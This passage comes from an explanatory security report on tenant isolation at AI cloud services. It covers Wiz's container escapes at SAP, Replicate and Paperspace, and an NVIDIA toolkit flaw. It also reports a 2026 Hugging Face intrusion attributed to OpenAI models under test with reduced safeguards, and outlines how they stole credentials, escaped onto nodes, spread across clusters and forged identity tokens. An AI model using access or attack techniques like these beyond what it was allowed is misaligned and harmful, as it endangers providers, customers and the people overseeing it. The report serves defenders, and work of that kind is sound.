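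GPUs make the strongest option expensive. If a provider assigns a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine, the chip sits idle between that customer's requests. Providers can split some NVIDIA chips into a few fixed partitions, which recovers part of the savings from sharing. They can also start a virtual machine only when a request arrives, but then the customer has to wait for the machine to start and the model to load.

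### If SAP's internal services had required passwords

Defence in depth means using several barriers so that an attacker who gets through one does not get everything. If all of the internal services in SAP AI Core had required passwords, the researchers would have faced a second barrier after getting past the network filter.

The researchers could have scanned the network and found the log collector, but not read the storage keys in its configuration. The six shared file systems would have denied them access to customers' training data, and Tiller, the installation server, would have denied them access too. They would have had no credentials for SAP's software registry and no way to start a pod with administrator rights, only a map of the network and a token for the Istio server. SAP would still have had a bug to fix, but this attack would not have exposed customers' cloud keys.

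Passwords help only if the attacker can't find them, or get around them as the researchers did at Replicate in 2024.

PEACH, Wiz's 2022 framework for reviewing tenant isolation, covers both kinds of weakness. The name stands for privileges, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene, which includes removing stray passwords and keys. SAP's failures were mostly in authentication, while Replicate's first fix dealt with encryption and privileges. Wiz also cites PEACH for the rule that designers should assume a vulnerability exists and keep at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization.

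### A true container escape

Better evidence for Luttwak's second reason came soon after the talk. In September 2024, Wiz found a critical flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many AI services use to give containers access to GPUs. Anyone who controlled the contents of a container could use the flaw to break out into the host.

The toolkit does part of its work on the host while a container is starting, before all the container's restrictions have taken effect. One of its tasks is to make certain library files from one folder in the container appear in another. Since a customer may have supplied those files, the toolkit first checks that every path stays inside the container. It then attaches the files one at a time, without repeating the check.

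The flaw was that attaching one file could change where the next path led after the toolkit had already checked that path. An attacker could prepare a container in which a path passed the check but pointed to the host's disk by the time the toolkit used it. At first, the attacker could only read that disk. But the researchers could also send commands to the host's container manager, and they used it to start a new container with full control of the machine.

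NVIDIA's first patch, in version 1.16.2, did not fully fix the vulnerability. The bypass received its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359, and version 1.17.4 fixed both flaws. Ben-Sasson and Riancho's slides for Black Hat in August 2025 still listed 1.16.2 as the fix, so anyone who relied on the slides alone would have remained exposed. The slides end by announcing CVE-2025-23266, another escape through the same toolkit, so 1.17.4 is no longer safe either.

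The flaw also affected gVisor. In Wiz's tests, an attacker could bring the host's files into a gVisor container, although taking over the whole machine required adjustments on some versions of Linux. gVisor examines a running program's requests, but the toolkit brought in the host's files from outside while the container was still starting.

The 2025 slides nevertheless recommend gVisor alongside virtualization. That is reasonable advice for a provider that now uses plain containers, because gVisor protects against many flaws in the host's kernel. It protects less well against flaws in GPU software that runs on the host. If each customer had a separate virtual machine with the toolkit inside it, the same escape would have reached only that customer's machine.

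### One flaw at three providers

Wiz had found one flaw that could be exploited at many cloud companies, so it could compare how well they coped with an attack that none of them knew about. Ben-Sasson and Riancho presented the results for two of the companies at Black Hat.

At Replicate, the researchers uploaded a malicious container again, but this time they escaped onto the node. They searched the host's files, starting with information about running programs, and found the password to the central Redis queue. The slides list the potential impact as reading and interfering with prompts and answers for public and private models. Replicate's 2024 repairs had made the queue hard to reach from inside a pod, but could not protect it from someone who controlled the node. All customers still shared one queue, which a single password opened. Separate queues, or passwords that each opened only one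 customer's part of the queue, would have limited the damage even after an escape.

The other case was Paperspace, the GPU service of the cloud company DigitalOcean. After escaping, the researchers found credentials on the node that let them list more than 700 machines in the cluster. They also used these credentials to look up a secret attached to a pod running Riancho's own test software. They concluded that an attacker could have reached customers' secrets, source code and models. As in 2024, the published evidence shows the team opening its own secrets with access that would also have worked on other people's.

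In 2025, Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld gave a talk that also covered Microsoft Azure at SecTor, a security conference in Toronto. All three tests began with an ordinary customer's workload. One had only a minor impact, in another the researchers moved to other systems and set off a response from the provider's defenders, and the third ended in a complete takeover of the service. In their abstract, the researchers do not say which outcome belongs to which company, but they attribute the differences to how each company had designed its service and followed good security practice.

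This is the best evidence so far on Luttwak's claim that containers are not enough on their own, because the flaw was the same each time. The escape worked at all three providers, which supports the claim. But whether it led to a minor incident or a takeover depended on which credentials the attacker found on the node and what they gave access to. Three providers are too few to show which design choice mattered most.

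### Two real intrusions at Hugging Face

Wiz's researchers stopped once they had proved their point, so their work doesn't show what an intruder would do next. Hugging Face has since disclosed two real intrusions.

The company announced the first at the end of May 2024, eight weeks after Wiz's report. It had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had read some of the secrets stored there, which customers' applications use to log in to other services. *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) quotes the company's statement that it had cancelled the affected tokens, removed tokens belonging to whole organisations and moved the secrets into a key management service. Hugging Face also urged users to switch to tokens with narrower permissions. The incident shows that people wanted what Spaces held, but Hugging Face did not explain in the statement how the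 intruder got in, so it does not show that tenant isolation had failed.

Hugging Face was much more open about the second. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that entered through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's own machines. The intruder then gained node-level control, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI said five days later that the intruder was a set of its own models, which it had been testing on cybersecurity problems with reduced safeguards.

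Hugging Face followed this on 27 July with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT company noze.

The first weakness let the intruder read files on the processing machine, including its passwords, without running any code. A dataset's configuration could name files to load, and the software checked web addresses against an approved list but did not check paths on its own disk. The security software company Elastic notes that this list had blocked the intruder's earlier attempts to reach the metadata service. The second weakness let the intruder run code in a production pod and so bypass the list.

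From there, the attack closely resembled the one Wiz had published in April 2024. The intruder obtained the node's credentials from the metadata service and used them to log in to the cluster as the node. Wiz had recommended a setting that keeps pods from reaching those credentials, and Hugging Face had said that it had resolved all issues related to Wiz's exploit. Yet noze reports that the company blocked pods from the metadata service across the whole cluster only after the 2026 intrusion. Hugging Face may have repaired the systems that Wiz tested and missed the ones that process datasets, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

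The intruder went much further than Wiz had. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a security blog's analysis of the timeline, follows the remaining steps:

1. As the node, the intruder asked the cluster for tokens that belonged to a storage program. That program had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster.
2. The intruder created a pod with the host's disk attached, took full control of the node and spread to eleven nodes.
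3. It read the cluster's stored secrets, one of which contained 136 keys. Among the secrets was a credential shared between clusters, which gave it administrator rights on two of them within one second.
4. It also found a private signing key, which let it issue valid identity tokens for itself.

After the initial break-in, the intruder rarely needed another software flaw. It used credentials that the clusters accepted and permissions that Hugging Face had already granted. The pod in step 2 crossed the boundary between container and host only because the cluster allowed it to. According to noze, the shared credential in step 3 had administrator rights because of a provisioning error.

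The intruder had write access to some of Hugging Face's internal code and opened a pull request, a proposal to change it. But trackr.live reports that a policy on what the build system may run stopped malicious changes to the build scripts. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, or with its published software. The customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets of solutions to cybersecurity tests. These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, and noze pointed out that no independent forensic report had confirmed them.

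Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected the activity as it happened but gave it too low a priority to alert the engineers on call. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The 2026 intrusion extends Wiz's argument to datasets. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik had warned that a customer's model is code, and this attack used a dataset to the same effect. As in 2024, when Spaces built customers' containers, the weak point was a step in which the provider's own software handled a customer's upload. A virtual machine around the processing program would have made the node harder to take over, but it would not have protected the passwords in that program's environment or reduced the permissions of the stolen credentials.

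### Advice to providers and customers

In 2024 the speakers urged providers to improve their isolation and sandboxing so that an attacker could not move from one customer to another. A year later, Ben-Sasson and Riancho gave more specific advice, telling providers to stop relying on containers as the only barrier, add virtualization or a safer container technology such as gVisor, and keep critical software up to date.

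Later evidence suggests that providers should first block pods from the metadata service, require logins on internal services and limit each credential to one task. These measures take far fewer resources than giving every customer a virtual machine, and they would have interrupted most of the attacks described here. They would not have stopped the NVIDIA escape, however, so a provider that runs untrusted containers on GPUs still needs a virtual machine for each customer.

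Customers can do less, because they can't see a provider's internal barriers. The speakers advised them to plan for a provider failure that exposes their data, and Luttwak told TechTarget that companies should check the security of the models and open-source tools they use. An insurer that trains a model on past claims, for example, could remove policyholders' names before uploading the data, give the provider a key that opens only the claims folder, and replace that key after any incident. After both of its intrusions, Hugging Face recommended replacing access tokens. The insurer can also ask the provider whether its model shares a kernel with other customers' models, and whether one credential opens both its data and theirs.

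Ben-Sasson returned to the subject in *AI Security in the Wild*, a talk he gave with Dan Segev, a field technology chief at Wiz, at the RSAC security conference on 25 March 2026. Their threat model covers five layers of AI infrastructure, from training to deployment. Positive Technologies' *RSAC 2026 video recordings are already online!* (2026) highlights three of its threats: data leaks through misconfigured cloud tokens, tampering with the queues that carry messages between programs, and malicious pickle files. The Replicate attacks involved queue tampering, and the altered GPT-2 model at Hugging Face was a malicious pickle file. Less than four months after the RSAC talk, an intruder used one malicious dataset and overly broad credentials to take control of several Hugging Face clusters.
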